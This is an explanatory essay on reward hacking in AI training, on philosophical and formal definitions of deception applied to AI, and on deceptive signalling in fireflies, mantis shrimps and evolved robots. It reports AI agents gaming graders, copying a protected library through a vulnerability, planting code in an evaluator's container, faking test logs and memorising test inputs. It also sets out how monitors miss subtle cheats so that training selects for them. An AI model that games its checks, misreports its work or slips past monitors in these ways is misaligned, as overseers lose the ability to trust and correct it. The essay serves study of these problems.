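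The opposing claim is that a stronger search through possible behaviours finds more gaps, including some that nobody has patched because no weaker system could reach them. Researchers began to measure this before language models could do much work as agents.

### Early experiments on flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. They separately tracked how well the agents did on the true rewards. In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled cars trying to join a motorway. The true reward favoured short journeys, but a flawed version favoured high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. This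 raised the average speed because the more numerous cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but it left the passengers on the slip road stuck.

Five of the nine flawed rewards led to worse true performance. In four of those cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size, so a developer who had tested only smaller agents would have found no problem to fix. But greater capability didn't always do harm. When agents in the video game were rewarded for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks generally flew better and earned more points in the game itself.

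Pan and colleagues could see the damage because they had the true reward for comparison. Developers of language models usually have only a grader, which is often itself a trained model.

### How a learned grader goes wrong

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised ever more strongly against a reward model, a network that scores answers. Because human judgements are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its judgements, optimised a language model against a proxy, and tracked how the gold score changed.

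They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the model's choice of answers has moved from that of the starting model. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score, R, followed one of two curves:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The constant a reflects how much optimisation helps at the start, and b reflects how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. The table uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.3.

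| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gain in gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The gain is largest at d = a/2b, which here means choosing from about 43 answers. The answer the proxy scores highest is usually good when there are only a handful to choose from, but with 60,000 it is more likely to be an unusual answer that the proxy overrates. For example, it might be a very long answer if length correlated with quality in the proxy's training data. The proxy score keeps rising as the number of answers grows, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

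Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000, so it was a prediction beyond the data used to choose it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that their curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a model directly on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model.

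These results support the optimistic view more than one might expect. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so better graders delay the decline. A larger language model also did not over-optimise more. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but in this experiment the damage came from the amount of optimisation rather than the size of the model.

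The mathematics also covers a form of patching, in which developers pause training, collect fresh judgements and build a new proxy. If they split the training into k equal rounds, and a and b stay the same in each, the final gain rises by b d log k. With a = 1 and b = 0.5 in the reinforcement learning formula, one long round that takes d to 7.4 brings the gain back to about zero, while four rounds covering the same total distance give a gain of about 5.1. Gao and colleagues expect this to hold only up to some number of rounds.

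The number of fresh judgements needed also grows quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the divergence that developers allow. Allowing more divergence therefore helps only if the number of comparisons grows exponentially with it.

No model in these experiments manipulated its grader. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do so and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. OpenAI's agents have since tried to plant malicious code in the container that held their evaluator.

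### What training does to the rate

OpenAI's review of its training runs shows how gaming can spread. One task told an agent to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. The agent found a vulnerability that let it write files to where the library was stored, and it copied the library into its submission. In its chain of thought, which OpenAI quotes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent questioned whether this was allowed, then moved on with "We just need solve. Fine." It received a positive reward for the submission.

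Such probing became more common over the run as training rewarded some of it. It was especially common in tasks where the expected tools were missing or broken. OpenAI tries to repair these tasks, but the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. It also reports that the hacks it sees have become more complex as its models have become more capable.

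A rise during one company's run doesn't show that reinforcement learning always increases reward hacking, but two papers also found more hacking with it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that models with reinforcement learning in their post-training hack substantially more than models without it on the same tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models in an environment built for studying reward hacking. During the reinforcement learning stage, Qwen3-8B's hacking rate on a separate coding benchmark rose from 3% to 17%.

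But ordinary coding practice can leave a model fairly honest. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) took two models that had already been through character training and gave them further reinforcement learning, either on ordinary coding tasks or in a form that rewarded hacks. On impossible puzzles of the kind Zhong and colleagues designed, the models cheated 0.5% and 6.4% of the time after the ordinary training, compared with 52% and 13% after the training that rewarded hacks. On impossible software repairs, ordinary training lowered the cheating rate for both models. However, it also made both lie more on a separate honesty test, with one model's rate rising from 18.6% to 25.2%. Still, how much a model learns to cheat seems to depend heavily on whether cheating is rewarded during training, which depends on what the graders catch.

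### Rates across generations of models

Developers publish rates of reward hacking in the system cards for their models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on two sets of impossible tasks.

| Tasks and prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
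| Coding, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The later model hacked less in every row and responded better to being told not to. On the computer tasks, Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the instruction than without it. That difference could be chance, but it does not support relying on instructions alone.

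Such figures are safest to compare within a single card, because developers replace their tests as models outgrow them and sometimes report wrong numbers. Anthropic (2025), for example, corrected the rates for impossible tasks in its card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Other comparisons show no steady improvement. Newer models did better in only about half of the product families Li and colleagues compared, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often in METR's tests. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal.

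In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found evidence that gaming decreases as models become more capable. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set that combined them. For a database, a visible test might check sorting or joining tables separately, and a hidden one would require both in a single query. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, and stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores.

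Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but much of it could be ordinary poor work. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that had simply memorised the test inputs. But other programs failed because their parts did not work together, which also happens when a weak programmer is honestly trying to do the task. The gap may therefore be smaller in stronger models mostly because they are better programmers. Even so, customers get more working software from a stronger model, and anyone who forecasts that gaming must worsen with capability has to account for that.

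### Instructions and safeguards in products

The largest reduction on record comes from changing the software and instructions around the model. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task during hacking evaluations. This tendency could be more than 100 times lower with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products than with the lighter prompts it uses for research. One passage of OpenAI's technical report refers to the ChatGPT set-up and another to Codex, its coding product.

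OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and "can drop" does not describe an average result. The published figures also don't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software. The model's weights were presumably the same in both conditions, so the safeguards restrained a tendency that training had left in place. The safeguards are useful wherever they run, but they were absent from the evaluations that led to the break-in. Instructions can also become less effective on long jobs, and the wording that worked so well on GPT-5's puzzles did far less to stop it from cheating on software repairs.

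### Selection for cheats that nobody detects

Pope's argument for a technique that works 99% of the time assumes that nothing in training adapts to defeat it. But training against an imperfect grader does adapt in one respect, without any hostile aim, because the algorithm strengthens whatever behavior earned reward, including every cheat the grader missed.

Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its attempts, obviously in 8% and subtly in 2%. A monitor catches 90% of the obvious cheats and 10% of the subtle ones, so it flags 7.4% of attempts. Developers penalise the cheating it catches until the obvious cheats disappear, but the subtle ones stay as common as before, and the monitor now flags 0.2% of attempts. Measured cheating has fallen 37-fold, while actual cheating has fallen only fivefold. Nine in ten of the remaining cheats still earn reward, so further training could make them more common.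 OpenAI identified the copied library when it investigated after the break-in, but training had already rewarded the agent for it.

Score-seeking makes gaming harder to train away. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their experiments on o3, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that training against misbehaviour may only teach a score-seeker what the grader rewards, without changing its preferences. Penalising deceptive reasoning in the chain of thought carries a similar risk.

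Optimists can reasonably reply that a model that developers have corrected for a hundred different cheats may learn to avoid cheating in general, including the kinds no monitor catches. The lower rates for Mythos Preview on two quite different sets of tasks are what one would expect if this sometimes happens. Developers can also reward alternatives to cheating. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task and give credit for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should remove much of the reason to cheat, as it did when Zhong and colleagues let agents hand a task back. However, a model that earns credit for declaring tasks broken could learn to say the same of tasks that are merely hard.

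### Longer tasks and more of them

Even after a real fall in the hourly rate of cheating, a larger share of tasks can involve cheating if tasks get longer. Suppose developers halve the chance that an agent starts to cheat in any given hour of work, from 1% to 0.5%, while typical tasks grow from 50 hours to 200. If the chance is the same in every hour, the share of tasks with some cheating rises from 39% to 63%.

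The chance may not stay constant. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models playing a series of text games often needed several games to discover a hack, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. A long task gives an agent more time to find a hack and more work to use it on. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Letting agents refine their programs for longer did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

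The number of incidents also depends on how many tasks are run. A company that cuts its rate of gaming 100-fold and then runs 1,000 times as many tasks will have ten times as many incidents. AISI adds that the harm can grow even if the rate stays constant, because a more capable model may find cheats that do more damage and are harder to detect.

A falling cheating rate on an unchanged test is still good evidence that a model behaves better on similar tasks, and it can give some reassurance to a customer whose jobs are short and similar to those in the test. For longer work, developers would need to measure cheating rates on tasks as long as those their agents now do, and to estimate how many cheats their monitors miss. Checking a monitor against cheats that people have found, as AISI did, doesn't count cheats that both the people and the monitor missed.

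## Deception with and without intent

Monitors miss some cheats because the model's own account makes them look like honest work. When Claude Opus 4.1 defended an outdated setting as a matter of compatibility, for example, Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had made up the excuse or misunderstood the task. Whether this counts as deception depends on whether deceiving requires an intention. Four cases help to compare the answers:

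- A moth has wings the colour of bark, and a bird flies past it.
- Training has rewarded a robot hand for a pose in which, from the camera's angle, it seems to have grasped a ball.
- A model reports that its program works without having run it, and the program fails.
- A model writes in its chain of thought that it will mislead the grader, then submits a faked test log and passes.

### The traditional definition

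James Edwin Mahon gives the traditional definition of deception in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. By this definition, a trick that fools nobody is only an attempt to deceive. The deceiver doesn't have to lie, and can use a true statement that suggests something false.

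Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires intent. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers hold that Steffi has deceived him. Many others would say she only misled him, because they reserve "deceive" for what people do on purpose.

They also disagree about what the deceiver has to believe. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous. Michael didn't believe it was dangerous, so he hasn't deceived her on the traditional definition. The philosopher Thomas Carson proposed a version that covers him, because it requires only that the deceiver does not believe the claim to be true. Similarly, if the model has no view on whether the untested program works, its report is deceptive only on Carson's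 version, and only if the model meant someone to believe it. If it also claims to have run the tests, the traditional definition may apply too, since the model presumably knows that it didn't run them.

This definition is hard to apply to systems whose intentions are in doubt. In IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*, the security researcher Heather Roff points out that intending to deceive requires a theory of mind, meaning some grasp of what others believe and want, but that AI agents can learn to hide information or give false information without one. A developer who relies on a model's false report ends up with the same broken program whether or not the model intended to deceive.

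### Definitions by benefit and by function

Biologists had the same difficulty with animals. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus and eat the males that come, but nobody supposes that they have intentions about what the males believe. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition in 2010 that uses only probabilities and payoffs. The information that a signal m carries about a state of the world q is

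I(m, q) = log₂ [P(q | m) / P(q)]

The information a signal carries about a state is positive if the signal makes that state more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Misinformation is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. The sender's benefit replaces intention in this definition because it explains why the misleading signals are not accidental.

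In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis accept that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits the sender, but argue that Skyrms's formula counts too many signals as misleading. They imagine a species with three equally common types of female: terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic. A male chooses where to mate after receiving a female's signal. Terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, which in effect means "I am terrestrial or amphibious".

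Suppose an amphibious female truthfully signals that she is either terrestrial or amphibious. The male's probability that she is terrestrial rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so the signal carries misinformation, although his probability that she is amphibious rises by the same amount. He takes her to the beach, where she gets a payoff of 10 and he gets 8. If he had known her type, he would have chosen the water, where she would have got 2 and he would have got 10. The signal therefore meets all of Skyrms's conditions for deception, even though it is true. Fallis argued in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) that signals like this leave the receiver less well informed than they could have been but do not mislead them. An AI agent that truthfully reports a fault in "the database or the network", when it knows which one is at fault, may likewise be unhelpful without being deceptive.

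Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, object to the conditions about benefit and harm. People tell white lies that help the hearer, sometimes to their own disadvantage, and a bird with plenty of other prey loses little by missing one camouflaged moth. They also doubt that camouflage is a signal. On their definition, a state (a trait, behaviour or message) is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation or to keep someone from learning something, and it does so. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood, although it also makes a thumping noise.

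A function can come from natural selection or from someone's intention, so this definition covers both the moth and a politician's lie. It also separates deception from error. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator misinforms the others but does not deceive them, since such calls exist because they have warned of real predators often enough.

Artiga and Paternotte write about animals and people, but reinforcement learning also selects behaviour for its effects. The robot hand's pose persists because whoever judged the video mistook it for a grasp, so its function is to mislead them. Whether the false report about the untested program is deceptive depends on how the model learned to make such claims. If graders rewarded claims of success because they believed them, the claim's function is to produce that belief. If the model learned the phrase from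 programmers who mostly used it truthfully, the false report is an error like the monkey's. The wording could be the same in both cases, so researchers would need evidence about the training to tell them apart.

Most of these cases are what biologists call functional deception. This is behaviour that causes false beliefs in others and persists because those beliefs benefit the deceiver, whether or not the deceiver intends to deceive. For a system in training, the benefit is reward.

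### Definitions made for AI

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They don't require the system to have beliefs or goals, despite the word "pursuit". They look for a regular pattern of behaviour that would count as deceptive in a person and that makes sense as a way of promoting an outcome other than the truth, often one the system was trained for.

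A broad definition of deception can cover very different behavior. CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England that it would defend those waters. Language models also repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis, because developers trained them to imitate human writing. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts that such a definition is useful for classifying risks but finds it too coarse for identifying causes. A model may produce a falsehood because it is common in the training text or because the model predicts that it will mislead someone. Better training text might fix the first problem but not the second.

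Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, try to make intention testable. On their account, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get it anyway. The destruction of the car was a side effect, even though he foresaw it, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

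Means to an end count as intended. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans and, if necessary, to resist being switched off, because it would skip either step if the result were guaranteed. In symbols, an agent with policy π intends the outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

Here U is the agent's utility and E is its expected value. The inequality must not hold for any smaller set of outcomes, a requirement that excludes side effects.

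Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a definition of deception that Ward and others built on this kind of intention. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

If I stands for "intentionally causes", B for "believes" and D for T's decision, the conditions are

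I_S(D) ∧ B_T(φ) ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬B_S(φ)

Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true and would have acted differently had it observed φ to be false. The third condition requires only that S does not believe φ, as in Carson's version of the traditional definition.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. T cannot see S's strength and wants to attack only if S is weak. S gains 2 if T doesn't attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. T attacks only if it sees S retreat.

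| S's policy | Expected utility for S |
|---|---|
| Always defend | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak, and T never attacks | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0 |

S's best policy is to always defend, which is worth 2.9. If T were certain not to attack, S would do better with the honest policy, which would be worth 3.0. S therefore bluffs to prevent an attack, and has no interest in T's beliefs for their own sake. So when a weak S defends, it deceives T about its strength.

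Researchers can test whether a real system intends an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It dropped hints about a yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. It had therefore intended the user to say "banana" in particular.

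The test can also give a wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably just alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, but a naive reading of the result would imply that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Telling a model that reviewers will accept any report could similarly alert it that its honesty is being tested.

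### The four cases compared

The table assumes that the bird, judge, reader or grader was fooled.

| Definition | Camouflaged moth | Robot hand | Untested program | Faked log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | No | No, unless the hand has intentions | Only if the model meant the reader to believe something it did not believe itself | Yes, if the grader can have beliefs |
| Skyrms | Yes, if camouflage is a signal and the bird loses by it | Yes | If such reports are systematic and pay off | Only if it does this systematically |
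| Artiga and Paternotte | Yes | Yes | If the habit persists because people believe the reports | Yes, because the model intended it |
| Park and colleagues | Yes, if extended to animals | Yes | If it is part of a pattern | Only if it is part of a pattern |
| Ward and colleagues' test of intent | No | No, once training is over | If guaranteed acceptance would change the report | If a guaranteed pass would stop it |

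Fallis and Lewis's *Animal deception and the content of signals* points out that mimicry poses a difficulty for the functional definitions, even though the moth seems to be their easiest case. A receiver learns that it is facing either the real thing or a mimic, which is true, so it doesn't seem to have been misled. The same applies to a reviewer who knows that one in ten reports of success is false. Fallis and Lewis respond with a new account of what signals mean. The behavioural definition of belief offers another answer, because a reviewer who approves the program acts as though it works and so, by that definition, believes that it does. Likewise, T knows that some of the defenders it meets are weak, but still has a false belief when it spares a weak one.

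Whether the robot hand intends to get a good rating depends on what counts as the agent. If its developers guaranteed a good rating for any movement, the trained hand would still hold its pose, so it doesn't intend the rating. But a new hand trained under that guarantee would have no reason to learn the pose. Ward and colleagues' own example suggests testing the system after training. An agent trained on the video game CoinRun kept running to the end of the level when researchers put the coin right in front of it, so they concluded that it hadn't intended to get the coin.

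Park and colleagues define deception broadly but require a systematic pattern, so their definition may miss the faked log, a clear and carefully planned deception, if it happened only once. The traditional definition covers a single deception but may not apply when the grader is only a program, which may have no beliefs. This matters because the models in OpenAI's review were mostly trying to deceive automated graders. Under the behavioural definition of belief, a program that passes the log counts as believing the tests were run, because it acts as though they had been. The written plan is strong evidence of intent but, like any chain of thought, not proof. A useful second check would be to guarantee the model a pass and see whether it still fakes the log.

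### Which claim needs which definition

"Deception without a deceptive goal" can mean two things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In unintended deception, as with the robot hand, the behaviour persists because it misleads people, but the system doesn't choose it for that effect. In merely instrumental deception, as with the bluff in the war game, the system chooses the behaviour for its misleading effect, but only as a means to another goal.

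The premise that some ways of getting round a rule work by misleading people is true if deception occurs either with or without intent, so Park and colleagues' definition is sufficient for that premise. The claim that training favours misleading behaviour needs a functional definition of deception, and the evidence for it has to come from what training rewarded. Neither claim requires settling whether AI systems have intentions.

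The claim that a capable system will find new ways to mislead its overseers when they improve their checks depends on intent, at least in Ward and colleagues' sense. A second camera would expose the robot hand, which would keep holding its useless pose until someone retrained it. A model that faked a log to pass one check would also have a reason to look for a way past the next. Decker's comparison with metal fatigue therefore suits unintended deception much better than instrumental deception, although retraining the hand with two cameras could still produce a pose that fools both.

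The two kinds of deception also have different remedies. Rewarding honest reports of failure would remove the reason for instrumental deception, but a habit left over from training would persist until further training removed it. Neither kind has to involve scheming. METR's agent accidentally saw the answer and then widened its uncertainty range. It was probably deceiving on purpose, since it was responding to an unusual situation, but it may have been pursuing only a good score.

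## Deceptive signals that evolved in animals and robots

The robot hand held its misleading pose because training had rewarded it, and natural selection can produce deception similarly. Suppose a predatory insect gives off a light that faintly resembles another species' mating signal. If the resemblance brings the insect slightly more prey, it will tend to leave more offspring, and some of their lights will match the signal a little more closely. After many generations, the insects imitate the signal accurately without needing to know what their prey believe.

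### Fireflies, mantis shrimps and false alarms

A male firefly flashes as he searches for a mate, and a female of his own species flashes back. Females of several *Photuris* species also answer males of other species, many from the genus *Photinus*, to lure and eat them. According to *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, the prey contain defensive chemicals called lucibufagins, which *Photuris* fireflies cannot make themselves and which protect both the female and her eggs from predators.

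*Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi* notes that nobody has seen the males of these species hunt other fireflies. This would make sense if the trick evolved from the females' existing response to their own males. The trick does serious harm to the deceived species, so selection should favour males that are harder to fool, which can start an evolutionary arms race between the two species.

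Mantis shrimps deceive members of their own species. *Gonodactylus bredini*, about two inches long, lives in cavities in shallow tropical water and fights over them with limbs that can smash a crab's shell. It often threatens an opponent before a fight by spreading these limbs and raising its head. The biologist Eldridge Adams watched hundreds of confrontations in Panama. According to the University of Rochester, where he worked, the animals relied most on threats just after moulting, when their new skeletons were still soft. They could not have hurt an opponent then and would probably have died in a fight, but their threats often drove opponents off.

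Opponents may also get some honest information. *Differences in signal contrast and camouflage among different colour variations* reports that, in a related species of mantis shrimp, individuals with darker spots on their limbs have stronger weapons, and opponents take account of these spots during contests. A single display may therefore combine a signal that is easy to fake, such as a posture, with one that is harder to fake.

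The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, gives alarm calls when it sees a predator, and pied babblers are safer if they respond. But it also gives false alarms to steal the babblers' food. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* describes the false alarms as something babblers have to tolerate in return for the real warnings.

It is harder to say whether any animal gives a false alarm on purpose. Low-ranking great tits may give false alarms at feeders when higher-ranking birds are in the way, and *Selective selfishness in alarm calling behaviour* interprets this as a sign of sophisticated cognition. Golden snub-nosed monkeys give more apparently false alarms when competition for food is high, but *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* acknowledges that the call may be a general alert or a sign of distress in a tense crowd.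 Even if the calls do bring food, that would not show that the animal planned them, because it could be repeating a habit that had brought food before.

### Why receivers heed signals that may be false

In the 1970s and 1980s the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins argued that animals use signals to manipulate each other's behaviour. Receivers, in turn, evolve to predict what the signaller will do next, so each side's improvements put pressure on the other to adapt. This account makes deception easy to understand, but it doesn't explain why receivers heed signals at all. If most signals were false, animals that ignored them would do better.

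Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that signals can be honest because they handicap the animals that make them, and Alan Grafen modeled the idea mathematically in 1990. Suppose that a display makes rivals retreat, which gives any displaying animal a benefit of 3 units, but that displaying harms a strong animal by 1 unit and a weak one by 5. A strong animal then gains 2 units by displaying, and a weak one would lose 2. Only strong animals display, so rivals do well to treat the display as a sign of strength.

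Rufus Johnstone and Grafen showed in 1993 that such a system can survive some dishonesty, because signals need to be honest only on average. In the example, if a few weak animals could display at a cost of 1, they would display too, and rivals could not tell them from strong ones. Rivals would still do better to retreat from every display as long as these cheats were rare enough.

A simple calculation shows how rare they have to be. Suppose a receiver gains V by responding to an honest signal and loses L by responding to a false one, compared with ignoring the signal. If a share f of the signals is false, responding pays on average when

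(1 − f)V − fL > 0

which is the same as

f < V / (V + L)

With V = 1 and L = 4, the limit is 20%. Responding is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average if 10% of signals are false, but 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 if 30% are false.

The share of false signals an animal should tolerate depends on what it could gain or lose by responding. A true alarm may save a babbler's life, while a false one makes it lose a meal. If escaping a predator is worth 50 meals, the limit is 50/51, or about 98%, so the babbler should flee even if 19 alarms in 20 are false. A male firefly, by contrast, can die by answering a false signal. If that loss is much larger than the gain from a mating, he should be cautious even when only a small share of the females that answer are predators.

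High rates of dishonesty occur in nature. A male fiddler crab that loses its large claw can grow a lighter one that deters rivals but is a poor weapon. Up to 44% of males in natural populations have such a claw. At that rate, by the formula, a rival that always retreats from large claws benefits only if it loses less than about 1.3 times as much from a needless retreat as it gains by avoiding a strong male.

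A similar calculation applies to the signaller. Suppose that a newly moulted mantis shrimp gains 10 if it keeps its cavity, loses 20 if it is attacked, and gets 0 if it flees. If seven opponents in ten retreat from a threat, bluffing yields 7 − 6 = 1 on average, which is better than fleeing. If only six in ten retreat, it yields 6 − 8 = −2. When bluffs become too common, opponents that ignore threats do better, and as those opponents spread, bluffing becomes worse than fleeing. Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons showed in a game-theory model that a system of threats can remain stable even when some of them are bluffs. Adams compared it to draw poker, in which players see only their own hands and sometimes do best by raising the stakes on a weak one.

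The limit assumes that a receiver cannot tell true signals from false ones and either responds fully or not at all. A male firefly that approaches slowly may reduce his risk, which lowers L and lets him respond to less reliable signals. Receivers also take time to adapt, so the false share can exceed the limit for a while. Even below the limit, a receiver that responds to a false signal is worse off for doing so.

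### Robots that evolved to mislead each other

Biologists can rarely watch a deceptive signal evolve in animals. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) watched one evolve in simulated robots over 500 generations. They formed 100 colonies of ten robots and put each colony in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and the robots could tell them apart only at very close range. A robot gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. It could also turn on a blue light that the others could see, without losing points. But only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others risked being pushed away.

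A 240-bit genome set the strengths of the 30 connections in each robot's small neural network. The first genomes were random, so the first robots could not move or find food effectively. After each generation, the researchers selected the genomes of 200 robots and mixed and mutated them to make the next 1,000. They varied whether the robots in a colony were clones or unrelated, and whether they selected the best individuals or all the robots in the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times and compared the results with those from colonies whose blue lights they had disabled.

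| Robots in a colony | Selection of | Use of the blue light that evolved | Foraging compared with colonies without lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Near the food in 12 runs, near the poison in 8 | Better |
| Clones | Best individuals | Near the food or near the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Near the food or near the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Far from the food in all 20 runs | Worse |

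Useful signals evolved in three of the four combinations, although the researchers never rewarded honesty. A robot that helped its clones feed helped copies of its own genome, and under colony selection a robot's genome survived only if the colony did well. In colonies of clones selected as colonies, the robots that lit up near the poison avoided blue light in seven of the eight runs, so their signal was a warning. It was less effective than a signal at the food, scoring an average of 197 compared with 260. But none of these runs switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations, because changing only the signal or only the response would have disrupted the communication.

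Only unrelated robots selected as individuals evolved misleading light signals. In 17 of the 20 runs they were still attracted to blue light, even though it tended to come from places away from the food. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots lit up at random, so the area around the food became bluer as more of them gathered there. Selection would then have favoured robots that approached blue light, which would have given an advantage to robots that lit up elsewhere and drew competitors away. In line with this, attraction to blue light fell over the last 200 generations.

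Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested this explanation more closely, using only unrelated robots selected as individuals. They first forced the robots to light up at random half the time. Within a few generations, the light had become a useful guide to the food simply because successful robots stayed near the food. After generation 9, other robots were attracted to the light.

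To measure how useful the light was, the researchers divided a robot's view into four quarters and ranked them from most to least blue. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the time that the food lay in each of the ranked quarters, the information in the light is

I = (log 4 − H) / log 4, where H = −Σ p log p

I is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any of the ranked quarters and 1 if it is always in the same one. A value of 0.12 could mean that the food was in the bluest quarter 49% of the time and in the others 25%, 16% and 10% of the time.

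When the researchers let the robots' use of the light evolve, the information it conveyed rose to about 0.12 by generation 16 and then fell steeply. Robots that lit up at the food attracted a crowd, so selection favoured those that stayed dark there. After generation 52, robots lit up less often near the food than near the poison.

But the information in the light never fell to zero. As the light became a poorer guide, robots responded to it less, so lighting up near the food became less of a disadvantage and selection against it weakened. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. Reducing mutation 100-fold cut the use of the light near the food by a third. This did not reduce the information, because more robots now gathered there.

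In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, the same three researchers compared five levels of relatedness, with 30 populations at each. Signals became more reliable as relatedness rose. Among unrelated robots, signals were less reliable than in a control experiment where the robots could not see blue light, so selection had removed information that the robots would otherwise have given away by accident. How often robots lit up was a poor predictor of how reliable their signals were.

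### Whether the robots learned to lie

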